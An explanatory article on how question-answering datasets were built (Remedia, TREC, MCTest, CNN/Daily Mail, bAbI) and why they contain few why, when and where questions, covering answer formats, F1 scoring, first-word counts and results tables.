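# How question-answering datasets moved from generated to crowdsourced to spontaneous questions, and why they hold few why, when and where questions

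## How question-answering datasets are made and how question types are counted

A question-answering dataset is a collection of questions with accepted answers, which researchers use to train computer programs to answer questions and to measure how well they do it. Each question usually comes with a text from which the program has to find or work out the answer. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveys 60 such datasets in English. It reports that the questions came first from computer programs, then from paid online workers, and increasingly from people who wanted to know something for their own reasons. By its count, only 1.5% of the questions began with "why", 2% with "when" and 2.3% with "where".

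### Passages, answers and scores

A passage is the text that a question is about. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind one of the best-known datasets, gives an example passage on weather. The passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, lists the main forms of precipitation, and describes how it forms when droplets collide with rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud. Three questions go with the passage. The first, "What causes precipitation to fall?", has the answer "gravity". The second asks for a main form besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, and its answer is "graupel". The third, "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?", has the answer "within a cloud".

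Counting question types helps show what a dataset leaves untested. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) repeats a general definition from 2013: a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers can answer correctly, the machine can give an answer those speakers would accept. A dataset holds only some of these questions, so a program can score well on it and still fail at a type of question that the dataset hardly contains.

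Datasets also differ in the form of answer they require. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022), a broader survey, illustrates these forms with a one-sentence passage, "Einstein was born in 1879."

| Format | What the program receives with the passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Einstein was born in (blank). | 1879 |
| Multiple choice | When was Einstein born? (a) 1879, (b) 1880 | (a) |
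| Yes/no | Was Einstein born in 1880? | No |
| Extractive | When was Einstein born? | The fifth word of the passage |
| Free text | When was Einstein born? | 1879, in the program's own words |

All five concern the same date, but only three contain the word "when". A cloze item has no question word, so Dzendzik and colleagues left about 2.5 million cloze items out of their count.

The format also limits what a question can be about. An extractive answer must be a stretch of words copied from the passage. This makes the data fairly cheap to produce, since someone only has to write or collect questions and mark the answers in the text. But as Rogers and colleagues point out, the format hardly allows questions about anything the text leaves unstated, and reasons are often unstated. In an example from Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice dataset, a blogger was "a little nervous" but then found that some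 shoes felt fantastic. The question is why the writer felt nervous, and the right option is that the writer was unsure of the shoes' quality. The quoted passage doesn't state that reason, so an extractive dataset couldn't include the question. Multiple choice allows such questions, but good wrong options are hard to write. Free text allows any question but is hard to score, because most questions have many acceptable answers.

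For short answers two scores are standard. Exact match is 1 if the program's answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the program's words that also occur in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that the program produced:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) uses a SQuAD question about why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is "location", and a program answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". Exact match is 0. One of the program's thirteen words is in the reference, so precision is 1/13, recall is 1/1, and F1 is 2/14, or 0.14. Scorers commonly delete punctuation and the articles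 "a", "an" and "the" first, and *BOS Summary* (2026) still does this when it tests language models on QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in dialogue. Deleting the two articles here raises F1 to 0.17. Both F1 scores are very low, although the program's answer is better than the reference. On another question, the reference was "infrequent rain" and a program answered "rain", which got an F1 of 0.67 despite being wrong about the weather of Southern California.

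These examples were hand-picked, but the problem is common. Bulian and colleagues had people compare answers to SQuAD questions with the reference answers, and the raters judged 55% of the answers that were not exact matches to be equivalent. The problem is probably worse for explanations than for dates, since a reason can be worded in many more ways than a year can be written. Dataset builders therefore have a practical reason to prefer questions with short, fixed answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues list ease of evaluation among the benefits of extractive answers.

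### Who asks the question

Generated questions come from a program that fills in a template or blanks out a word in an existing sentence. Crowdsourced questions come from casual workers, usually hired online, who are paid to write them for a dataset. Spontaneous questions come from people who asked them for their own purposes, and researchers later collected them from search logs, forums or chat records. Dzendzik and colleagues use similar categories but add experts, who wrote the school and professional exams that some datasets reuse. Exam questions do not fit the sequence from programs to crowdworkers to users.

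Other datasets are also hard to classify. *CausalQA* (Bondarenko, Wolska and colleagues, 2022) sorts ten large datasets into artificial, user-generated and crowdsourced, and puts two collections of quiz questions, SearchQA and TriviaQA, in the user-generated group. Its own table of the same datasets lists both as "human-written", alongside the crowdsourced sets. Quiz writers write questions for their own purposes, but unlike most people typing into a search box, they already know the answers.

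The way a dataset is collected can affect its mix of question types even when the questions are spontaneous. GooAQ, another of the ten, collected about five million questions by giving Google's autocomplete a question word and recording how it finished the query. Users supplied the rest of each question, but GooAQ chose the first word. PAQ generated its 65 million questions with a language model trained on questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and a set of Google queries, so a generated dataset can also reproduce the habits of human askers.

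Rogers and colleagues regard the distinction between information-seeking and probing questions as the most fundamental. People ask information-seeking questions to get an answer they don't know, and probing questions to test someone or something on an answer they already know. The wording alone does not show which kind a question is. Their example is "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" A college applicant could type that into a search engine to find out, but it comes from SQuAD, where a crowdworker wrote it with the answer in view.

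Spontaneous questions are mostly information-seeking and crowdsourced ones mostly probing, but there are exceptions. In QuAC, one paid worker asked about a topic and a second, who alone had the Wikipedia article, answered, so the first was asking about things they had not read. In a later conversational dataset, annotators began dialogues with real Google queries, but by then nobody needed the answers. For question types, the asker's state of knowledge probably matters more than whether anyone was paid. A worker with a paragraph on the screen can ask only what the paragraph answers, whereas someone who has not seen it may ask for a reason it never gives. Rogers and colleagues note that people do not put complex questions to a search engine that they expect to fail, and they doubt that a "natural distribution" of all questions is a useful idea. Google queries are certainly not a representative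 sample of what a person asks in a day.

### What "why", "when" and "where" ask for

The answer to a why question can be one of several kinds of cause or reason. *A Survey on Why-Type Question Answering Systems* (2019) reports four: cause, motivation, circumstance and purpose. Bondarenko and colleagues give examples of most of these: why a mosquito bite itches (cause), why Jean Valjean took care of Cosette (motivation) and why gaming chairs look like racing seats (purpose). People do not always agree on which kind of answer fits a question. In *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of ambiguous questions about photographs, annotators' answers to "Why is this blue and green?" included "cold", "photosynthesis" and "it's vegetables".

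A when question asks for a time, and a where question asks for a place. Annotators who disagree on these questions mostly differ in how exact their answers are. For example, when asked what time of day a photograph showed, one annotator in the same study answered "morning" and another "4 o'clock".

### Counting by the first word

Millions of questions are too many to label by hand according to what each one asks for, so researchers sort them by their opening word. Dzendzik and colleagues sorted 6.8 million questions this way. Their groups are what, when, where, which, why, how, and who or whose, plus a yes/no group for questions that open with one of thirteen verbs such as "did", "is" or "can", and an "other" group for the rest. The method takes little work and is easy to repeat. Under it, the three questions on precipitation count as two what questions and one where question. None counts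 as a why question, although the first asks for a cause.

That is the typical error, and it takes several forms:

| Question | First-word group | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| What causes precipitation to fall? | what | a cause |
| How come the bread did not rise? | how | a cause |
| Can broccoli cause constipation? | yes/no | whether a cause operates |
| In what year was Einstein born? | other | a time |
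| What time of day is it? | what | a time |
| Which country was Einstein born in? | which | a place |
| Why you need an air fryer | why | nothing; it is a headline |

Dzendzik and colleagues acknowledge that a question word doesn't always come first, as in "About how much does each box of folders weigh?" In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text, 42% of questions are counted as "other" because they don't start with any of the listed words.

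The best measurement of how many why questions keyword searches miss is by Bondarenko and colleagues, who had two annotators read 1,000 questions, 100 from each of their ten datasets, and mark those that required causal reasoning. The annotators disagreed fairly often, but after discussion 86 questions counted as causal. The word "why", anywhere in the question, found 59% of them. The words "cause" and "causes" found another 11%, and "how come" and "how did" another 7%. All the researchers' rules together found 80%, and the remaining causal questions contained none of the listed phrases.

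The 59% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 86 questions, most of them probably from a single source. The rules matched 48% of the questions in ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and under 3% in each of the other nine datasets. The category also includes questions about effects, such as what increasing water vapor leads to. Still, a much larger body of text gives a similar ratio. Translated versions of the rules found 81.7 million causal questions in a 2012 log of the Russian search engine Yandex, and about 50 million of those, or 61%, were why questions. If a first-word count generally caught about 59% of the questions that ask for causes, the survey's 1.5% would rise to roughly 2.5%, so such questions would still be uncommon.

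SQuAD allows a rough check for times and places, because Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted part of the dataset by type of answer. Dates made up 8.9% of the answers, while only 6.3% of SQuAD questions in the later survey start with "when". Although the two figures come from different portions of the data, they suggest that at least three in ten questions answered by a date start with some other word. The figures for places are closer, at 4.4% of answers and 3.8% of questions, but this is partly chance. "Within a cloud" answers a where question without being a named location, and "Germany" can answer a question that starts with "which country".

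The count can also be too high, because a title can contain the word "why" without being a question. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 732,752 Reddit titles from 2023 that contained "why" and used a language model to pick out the real questions. The model rejected 8% of the posts that had only a title and 11% of those with text below it. The air-fryer headline in the table is the paper's example of a rejected title. Human raters disagreed with the model on about one in ten of the titles it accepted, so the true excess may be larger. This error mainly affects counts of spontaneous questions, because it arises in forum posts, and hardly affects datasets whose makers told workers to write questions.

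The largest group, what questions, is the least informative, because a what question can ask for a cause, a time, a place, a definition, a name or a method. *Controllable Open-ended Question Generation with A New Question Type Ontology* (Cao and Wang, 2021) compares "How do you get a teenager out of a gang?" with "What is the best way to get teenagers out of gangs?", which ask for the same information. It proposes ten types based on what the asker wants to know, including cause, consequence, procedure and example, and *Multimodal QUD* (2026) adapts six of them to questions about scientific figures. Sorting by meaning can change the counts considerably. *Inquisitive Question Generation for High Level Text Comprehension* (2020) found that 38.7% of 120 questions readers had asked about a text were causal, counting paraphrases such as "what is the reason that".

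But people have to do this kind of sorting, and they disagree, and Cao and Wang labelled only 4,959 questions. Their scheme also has no type for questions about times or places, because they wanted questions with long answers and discarded those with short ones. *TEQUILA* (2019) counts a question as temporal if it contains a time expression or a word such as "before", or if its answer is a time. That includes "in what year" questions, but also "Neymar's last club before joining PSG", which asks for a football club. Researchers therefore still use question words as a shortcut. *What Are You Really Asking For?* (2026), a study of what learners ask virtual instructors during resuscitation training, starts by taking "why" as a sign of a conceptual question and "where" and "when" as signs of a factual or practical one.

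## Remedia and TREC: school tests and the first questions from search logs, 1999 to 2000

Some early question-answering programs relied on question words too. *Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) described a program of the same name and tested it on reading exercises for schoolchildren. The researchers, who worked at the American research organisation MITRE, bought the exercises on paper from the publisher Remedia. Each exercise in the series, called "The 5 W's", is a short imitation news story with one question each for who, what, when, where and why.

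Each type therefore made up about a fifth of the questions, with an occasional "how" question. The balance was meant to help children practise the five question words. MITRE chose school tests because the stories, questions and answer key already existed, and because a program's score could be compared with a child's. The collection, which researchers came to call the Remedia corpus, has 55 stories for developing a program and 60 for testing it, which gives 300 test questions.

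A sample story, datelined Washington, D.C., 1964, is about the Library of Congress. The first four questions are about who gave books to the new library, what the national library is called, when it burned down and where it is. The fifth is "Why were some early people called 'men of the written tablets'?" According to the story, early books were written on clay tablets, and the next sentence gives this name for the people who looked after them. The story doesn't link the two facts with a "because", so readers have to infer that the first explains the second.

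### How Deep Read and Quarc chose a sentence

Deep Read answered each question by picking the sentence of the story most likely to contain the answer. It treated the question and every sentence as unordered sets of words and counted the words they shared. If sentences tied, it preferred matches on longer words, and then the earlier sentence.

Counting shared words works badly for the question "Who gave books to the new library?" The right sentence, "By giving it 6,457 of his books ...", shares only the word "books" with the question, while the sentence in which the library "burned to the ground" shares "library", "to" and "the". Hirschman and colleagues added steps that help in such cases. Reducing words to their stems lets "giving" match "gave". A name tagger marks Thomas Jefferson as a person, which counts as another match because the question starts with "who". A filter then ranks sentences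 that mention a person above those that don't.

For scoring, an annotator marked the sentence or sentences that best answered each question. The annotator found no good enough sentence for 11% of the questions, so no program could score above 89%. A random choice would be right about 5% of the time, since the stories average about 20 sentences. With simple word counting, the program chose a marked sentence for 28% of the questions, and the best fully automatic version did so for 33%. The highest score, 36%, came only after people had marked the names and what each pronoun referred to by hand.

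Why questions were by far the hardest for Deep Read, which scored around 20% on a slightly different measure, the share of the answer key's words that the chosen sentence contained. Hirschman and colleagues give two reasons. To answer a why question, a system must know how statements in a text relate, for example that one gives the cause of another. The answer also tends to be a whole clause, often a separate sentence, so it may share few words with the question. A name or date usually appears in a sentence that repeats much of the question.

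A year later, in *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests*, Riloff and Thelen tested Quarc on the same stories. Quarc is a program that scores sentences using a separate set of hand-written rules for each question word. For most question types, a verb shared with the question earns a sentence 6 points and any other shared word earns 3, excluding very common words. For a where question, a sentence gets 4 more points for a preposition such as "near" and 6 more for a known place name. For a when question, Quarc normally considers only sentences that contain a time expression. It can also answer when and where questions with the story's dateline, which gets 20 points if the question contains the word "this".

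That last rule shows how shallow the method was. The Library of Congress exercise asks "Where can this library be found?" and "When did this library burn down?" The published rules would select the dateline as the answer to both questions, which gives the correct place, Washington, D.C., but a year, 1964, that is off by 150 years.

The why rules work differently because Riloff and Thelen noticed that the reason is often next to the sentence that best matches the question. Quarc finds that best match and then discards the word scores. It gives 3 points to the best match, 3 to the sentence before it and 4 to the sentence after it. A sentence gets another 4 points if it contains "want", and another 4 if it contains "so" or "because". For the question about the men of the written tablets, the best match is the sentence that introduces the name, and the reason is in the sentence before. Both would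 get 3 points. Quarc breaks ties on why questions in favour of the later sentence, so it would return the sentence that only repeats the question.

Quarc found the right sentence for 40% of the questions, without any marking by hand. The results by question word were:

| Question word | Sentences marked by a person | Sentences chosen by word overlap with the answer key | Marked by a person, all tied sentences allowed |
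|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 41% | 49% | 42% |
| What | 28% | 31% | 44% |
| When | 55% | 28% | 62% |
| Where | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Why | 28% | 27% | 33% |
| All | 40% | 37% | 46% |

What and why questions tie for last place on the main score, in the first column. Riloff and Thelen considered what questions the most difficult, because they asked for such a variety of things that few general rules applied. The last column suggests that the two types failed for different reasons. When Quarc could return every sentence that shared the top score, what questions gained 16 percentage points and why questions only 5. For many what questions, the right sentence tied for the top score but Quarc picked another, whereas for most why questions the right sentence was not among the top scorers. Part of the gain for what questions comes from more guesses, since Quarc returned 2.8 sentences per what question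 and 1.8 per why question.

With about 60 questions of each type, differences of a few points mean little. The when result also depends on the scoring, and halves if a program rather than a person selects the acceptable sentences. Why questions are still last or joint last in every column, and they were also the hardest for Deep Read. *A Question Answering System Developed as a Project in a Natural Language Processing Course*, by Wang, Auer and colleagues, reports a third attempt with worse results, in which students at Purdue University trained several classifiers on the Remedia stories. The best neural network got 14% overall and about 3% on why questions, which is below chance. When another classifier ranked all the sentences of a story, the position of the right answer to a why question looked random.

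Remedia is too small to support many conclusions about machines, but it gave why questions the same weight as the others, so a program's weakness on them was easy to see and lowered its score.

### TREC in 1999: questions written for a contest

The other early test came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 1999 it added a contest, or "track", for question answering. Programs had to search a large document collection for each answer, rather than read a supplied passage. They returned up to five extracts in order of confidence, each limited to either 50 or 250 bytes (roughly, characters). Each question scored 1 divided by the rank of the first correct extract, such as 1/3 for third place, or 0 if no extract was correct. A program's overall score was the average over all questions,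 called the mean reciprocal rank.

The TREC contest covered any subject, but from the outset NIST limited it to "fact-based, short-answer questions", as NIST's *Question Answering Collections* explains. This left little room for why questions.

The first contest, TREC-8, had 200 questions. According to NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data* (2002), most came from the participating teams or from NIST's assessors, the people who judged the answers. A few came from the logs of FAQ Finder, a system for looking up frequently asked questions, so the set was not wholly artificial. Whoever submitted a question also supplied its answer, which makes most of the questions probing questions. NIST later dropped two because the documents did not answer them.

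Some of the questions read like newspaper sentences turned into questions. One in Georgetown University's *TREC-8 Questions* asks the size of an Alaskan refuge and describes it as one "to preserve unique wildlife and wilderness value". Someone who just wanted to know how big the refuge was probably wouldn't put it that way. A question made from an article tends to keep the article's words, which helps programs that work by matching words. *Question Answering using a large NLP System*, Elworthy's report on Microsoft's entry in the following year's contest, gives the example of the 1999 question "What is the brightest star visible from Earth?", which a program can answer just by finding a text with the phrase "Sirius, the brightest star visible from Earth".

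Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether an extract answered a question, though the comparison between programs stayed stable. They also found the questions hard to reuse after the contest, because a new program rarely returns exactly the extract that an assessor has already judged.

### TREC in 2000: questions from logs

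For TREC-9, the second contest, the organisers went to the records of what people had typed into two public services. One was Encarta, Microsoft's electronic encyclopedia, and the other was Excite, a web search engine that had made a log available for download. NIST's *Source of Questions*, a slide from the organisers' presentation, gives the make-up of the 693 questions:

- 186 were questions that Encarta users had typed, taken word for word.
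- 314 were new questions based on ideas in the Excite log.
- 193 were rewordings, which assessors made from 54 of the other questions.

The organisers created the questions without consulting the documents, and assessors checked only afterwards that the collection contained an answer. The organisers would have preferred to use users' own words throughout, but the logs contained too few well-formed questions because people mostly searched with a few keywords and no question word.

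Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, says that TREC-9 used "actual users' questions". That is strictly true of only 186 of the 500 original questions, or 37%. The other 314 were based on Excite queries, so their topics came from users, but the organisers may well have added the "who", "where" or "when". The set is therefore good evidence of what people looked up, but weaker evidence of how they worded their questions.

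Elworthy sorted both years' questions by type with a program that analysed their grammar. Grouped by question word, his counts give these shares:

| Type | 1999 (200 questions) | 2000 (693 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| What or which, except for times | 35.5% | 50.6% |
| Who | 24.0% | 16.6% |
| How, including how many | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Where | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| When | 9.0% | 6.9% |
| What year, and similar | 3.0% | 1.9% |
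| Why | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Not classified | 3.5% | 6.5% |

Each year's set contained two why questions. In 2000 they were "Why can't ostriches fly?" and "Why is Jane Goodall famous?", which an assessor had reworded from "Who was Jane Goodall?" Among the 500 original questions in Georgetown University's *TREC-9 Questions*, 60 start with "where", 40 with "when" and one with "why". A few others ask for a cause or purpose in different words, such as "What caused the Lynmouth floods?" and "How did Bob Marley die?"

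Where questions made up 12% of TREC's original questions and when questions 8%, several times their shares in the survey by Dzendzik and colleagues. Why questions made up only 0.2%, a much smaller share than in the survey. The shortage of why questions is therefore older than crowdsourcing, while TREC shows no shortage of when and where questions. But the TREC figures don't show how rarely Encarta's users asked "why", because NIST accepted only questions with short factual answers and may have passed over many others.

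The change of source also changed what who questions asked for. In 1999 every question in Elworthy's main who category asked for a name, as in "Who is the richest person in the world?" In 2000 many gave a name and asked for a description, as in "Who is Desmond Tutu?" A count by first word would not show this change, because both kinds start with "who". Elworthy's program had rules only for finding names, and its mean reciprocal rank in this category fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Its score on when questions rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.45. It scored 0.5 on why questions in both years, but there were only two a year, too few to show much about its performance.

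The organisers noticed the same thing. Another slide of NIST's *Source of Questions* lists more realism and much more ambiguity among the effects of using logs, with "Who is Colin Powell?" as an example, and adds that assessors found the questions harder to judge. The best programs answered about 70% of the questions in 1999 and 65% in 2000. Voorhees still considers the 2000 result a significant advance, because users' questions made the task considerably harder. Some of the added difficulty probably came from other changes listed in NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track*, including a larger document collection and a new requirement that the cited document support the answer.

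TREC-9 also does not fit the order in which Dzendzik and colleagues tell the story, because NIST was taking questions from users sixteen years before crowdworkers wrote SQuAD. NIST could collect only a few hundred questions, which was enough to test a program but far too few to train the neural networks that came later. MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two later datasets of questions typed into search engines, used the same kind of source but collected many more questions.

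## CNN/Daily Mail and bAbI: questions made by program

Neural networks need many questions because they start without hand-written rules and learn from worked examples, adjusting many numbers until their outputs fit. Before 2015, nobody had a large enough collection of examples for reading comprehension. Two research groups then wrote programs to make the questions. Google DeepMind wanted a large dataset and produced CNN/Daily Mail, which has about 1.4 million questions. Facebook produced bAbI, a set of 40,000 questions, to control what each question tested.

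### MCTest and the cost of writing by hand

The main handwritten alternative was MCTest. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid online workers to invent short stories for young children and write four multiple-choice questions about each. The stories were about 150 to 300 words long, and the software rejected words that a seven-year-old was unlikely to know. In one story, a turtle called James pulls pudding off the shelves of a grocery store, then goes to a restaurant and orders 15 bags of fries. One question is where James went after the grocery store. At least two questions per story had to depend on more than one sentence, to make it harder for a program to succeed by matching words.

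Dzendzik and colleagues found that 12% of MCTest's questions start with "why", about eight times the share across all the datasets they counted. Less than 2% are "when" questions. The instructions that Richardson and colleagues describe set no quota for question words. The fictional stories probably encouraged "why" questions because characters do things for reasons, and the multiple-choice format let workers offer the reason as an option.

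But MCTest has only 660 stories and 2,640 questions. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) points out that it is very difficult to train a statistical model on so few, and that the best programs for MCTest still relied heavily on features researchers had designed by hand. Stories in the larger batch cost $4 each, or $1 per question, so 1.4 million questions would have cost $1.4 million at that price.

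### From a news summary to a question

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, found a cheaper source. The websites of CNN and the Daily Mail summarised each article in a few bullet points, which reworded the article instead of copying its sentences. A program could therefore remove a name from a bullet and ask for it back, and the article would contain the answer in different words. The procedure has four steps:

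1. The program takes an article and one of its bullets. One Daily Mail article was about a BBC producer whom the television host Jeremy Clarkson had allegedly struck. Its bullet was "Producer Oisin Tymon will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says."
2. Language software finds the entities, meaning people, places, organisations and other named things, and works out which expressions refer to the same one.
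3. The program removes one entity from the bullet. This leaves the cloze question "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", with the answer "Oisin Tymon". Removing Clarkson's name from the same bullet would give another question.
4. The program replaces every entity in the article and the question with a numbered marker. Tymon becomes ent193, Clarkson ent212 and the BBC ent381, so the correct answer is now "ent193". The numbers change every time the network loads the item.

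The markers are meant to stop a network from answering from general knowledge. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a Daily Mail headline about a "hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A program that has seen enough Daily Mail headlines will fill in "cancer" without reading the article, but it can't do that when the answer is a marker whose number keeps changing.

The best networks of 2015 found the right entity for about 64% of the CNN questions and 69% of the Daily Mail questions. They used attention, a technique that weights each word of the article by how relevant it seems to the question. Always choosing the entity that the article mentions most often scored 33% and 26%. A simple rule that compared the words around each candidate with the words of the question did surprisingly well, at 51% and 56%. Hermann and colleagues attributed this to bullets that share many words with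 the article, and expected the rule to do much worse on real questions.

### Why no blank asks for a reason

Every answer in CNN/Daily Mail is an entity, because the program removes nothing else. A reason is usually a clause, such as "because he had apologised", and no single marker stands for a clause, so the program can't produce a why question. At most, it could leave a blank for a named cause, such as a disease.

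Some of the bullets do mention reasons. One that Chen and colleagues quote reads "pilot error and snow were reasons stated for X plane crash". The question contains the reasons, and the reader has to supply a name. In another, the blank is the person who "says he understands why" a player won't come to his tournament. A keyword search for "why" would count that item as a why question, although the answer is a person.

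Times seem to be missing as well. In the Clarkson item, "Wednesday" and "Friday" stay as ordinary words, so the program had no marker to remove. Places do get markers, and some blanks amount to where questions. In one bullet, a car bomb goes off near a police vehicle "in X". The network answered with the province, but the answer key had the city. Hermann and colleagues concede that nobody could tell which was meant, an ambiguity a person could have avoided by asking "In which city?"

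The survey's first-word count omits cloze questions, so it reflects none of this. If Dzendzik and colleagues had included the CNN/Daily Mail questions, none of which asks why, the overall share of why questions would have fallen from 1.5% to about 1.2%.

### What the CNN questions require

Chen and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen CNN questions and sorted them by what a reader needs in order to answer. They also recorded how many of each kind their own neural network got right:

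| What the question requires | Questions | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words around the blank and the answer | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Inferring the answer from partial clues | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because the software linked names wrongly | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

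The last two rows make up a quarter of the sample, so Chen and colleagues expected scores to level off at around 75%, apart from some lucky guesses. Their network had already scored 73.6% on the full CNN test. Results over the following months largely matched this forecast. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) lists several later networks with scores between 73% and 75% on CNN, and combinations of networks with slightly higher scores.

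The row for several sentences is the most relevant to question types. Hermann and colleagues had written that the majority of questions needed more than one sentence, but Chen and colleagues found only two that did in a sample of 100. The sample is small, but even if all 25 of the faulty or ambiguous questions had needed several sentences, the total would be 27%. CNN/Daily Mail had over a million examples for networks to learn from, but very few of them required relating separate statements, as Deep Read had needed to do to answer why questions. Networks did learn to recognise paraphrases from the dataset. The network answered 39 of the 41 paraphrase questions correctly, against 32 for a conventional program with hand-designed features.

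### bAbI: a small simulated world

In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) had a program write the passages as well as the questions. The program simulates a world like a text adventure game, typically with four people, six places and three objects. The people can go somewhere, pick something up, put it down or give it to someone else. Simple constraints keep the world coherent. For example, nobody can drop an object they aren't holding.

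A story starts as a list of commands, such as "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". A small grammar turns the commands into sentences and varies the wording, for example by using "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took" for "get". The program then fills in a question template, here one for the location of an object, and looks up the answer in the simulated world. Joe has the football and is in the playground, so the football is in the playground too.

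bAbI has 20 kinds of question, called tasks, and each tests one skill, such as counting, negation or combining two facts. Only the last task, on people's motives, has why questions. Its sample story begins "John is hungry. John goes to the kitchen. John grabbed the apple there." Then Daniel gets hungry too. The questions are "Where does Daniel go?", with the answer "kitchen", and "Why did John go to the kitchen?", with the answer "hungry".

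As in the Remedia story about the men of the written tablets, no "because" links the reason to what it explains. But in bAbI a fixed rule sends hungry people to look for food, and the network is trained on hundreds of examples of such rules. The reason also fits into one word, such as hungry, thirsty or tired, because the simulation stores a motive as a state of the person. Weston and colleagues limited answers to single words or lists of words so that they could mark each answer right or wrong.

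These why questions are easy. The simplest program that Weston and colleagues tried, which learned to predict the answer from short word sequences, averaged 34% over the 20 tasks but scored 76%, its best result, on the task about motives. Deep Read, by contrast, had done worst on why questions. Why questions are evidently hard largely because there are many possible reasons and many ways to word them, and bAbI removes nearly all of that variety.

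### How the templates fix the mix

Weston and colleagues made 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions for each task. Each task is therefore exactly 5% of the dataset, and the mix of question words follows from the templates:

| Tasks | Sample question | Share of bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 14 | Where is Mary? | 35% where |
| 6, 9, 10, 17, 18 | Is John in the playground? | 25% yes/no |
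| 4, 8, 15, 16 | What is Daniel holding? | 20% what |
| 7 | How many objects is Daniel holding? | 5% how many |
| 19 | How do you go from den to kitchen? | 5% how |
| 5 | Who gave the cake to Fred? | 3.3% who, 1.7% what |
| 20 | Why did John go to the kitchen? | 3.1% why, 1.9% where |

The split within tasks 5 and 20 is inferred from the survey's totals, and the rest from the sample questions. The rows add up exactly to the figures Dzendzik and colleagues report for bAbI of 36.9% where questions, 3.1% why questions and no when questions. Where questions are also common in other descriptions of the dataset. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) lists the question forms of 12 tasks, and six of them ask only "where". In the published code, *bAbI tasks*, the programs behind the first three tasks are named WhereIsActor, WhereIsObject and WhereWasObject.

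The figures for bAbI therefore have nothing to do with what people want to know. bAbI has more where questions than any other kind because a person's location is the easiest thing to track in a world where people mostly walk about. A second task on motives would have roughly doubled the share of why questions. The same is true of other datasets made from templates, such as the later emrQA on medical records, but not of questions written by language models, because the models don't work from a fixed list of templates.

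There are no when questions partly because of how the questions are worded. Task 14 is about time, and its stories describe what happened yesterday, in the afternoon and this evening. But its questions are phrased like "Where was Julie before the park?", so a first-word count puts them under "where". A network has to work out the order of events to answer, but the answer is a place.

The language in bAbI is very repetitive. Dzendzik and colleagues found only 152 different words in it, counting all forms of a word as one, compared with more than 3,300 in the larger part of MCTest, even though that part has a twentieth as many questions. "Where is Daniel?" appears 2,007 times in bAbI, more than all its why questions combined. bAbI holds 0.6% of the questions in the survey's first-word count but about 9% of the where questions, so where questions would look slightly scarcer without it.

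### Networks that see only half of each item

A network can also score well using only the question or only the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) measured this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with gibberish that still contained the possible answers. For the passage-only test, they kept the passage and gave it a random question.

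Besides CNN and bAbI they tested two other cloze datasets. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the opening sentence of one news article and supplies a second article on the same events as the passage. It leaves the other names in place. The Children's Book Test takes 21 consecutive sentences from a book and removes a word from the last one. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | Complete items | Question only | Passage only |
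|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| bAbI task 1, where a person is | 100% | 18% | 53% |
| bAbI task 2, where an object is | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| bAbI task 20, motives | 100% | 70% | 100% |

These results are fairly favorable to CNN. A network given only the passage scored just five points above what Hermann and colleagues got by always choosing the most frequent entity, so it may have learned little more than to do the same. Kaushik and Lipton considered CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze datasets they tested, and suggested that the markers were the reason. Who-did-What has no markers, and a network that never saw the real question got more than half of its answers right, compared with about 30% for guessing. In the Children's Book Test, the 20 sentences of story did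 not help in predicting the missing verbs.

A network given only the passage scored more than 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. Some of those are yes/no tasks, where random guessing would do nearly as well. The problem is more serious in task 20, which contains all the why questions. The question-only score of 70% makes sense, since why questions make up about 62% of the task, and a network that has learned to associate kitchens and apples with hunger can answer many of them without a story. The passage-only score of 100% is stranger, because that network isn't told whether the answer should be a place or a motive. The stories probably follow such a regular pattern that the network can predict the question from the last sentence.

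The network did poorly on several bAbI tasks even with complete items, so these results need careful interpretation. On task 3 it got 39% with the right questions and 60% with random ones, which reflects the network more than the task. Weston and colleagues had reached 100% on task 3 with a different network, although they trained it with the relevant sentences marked.

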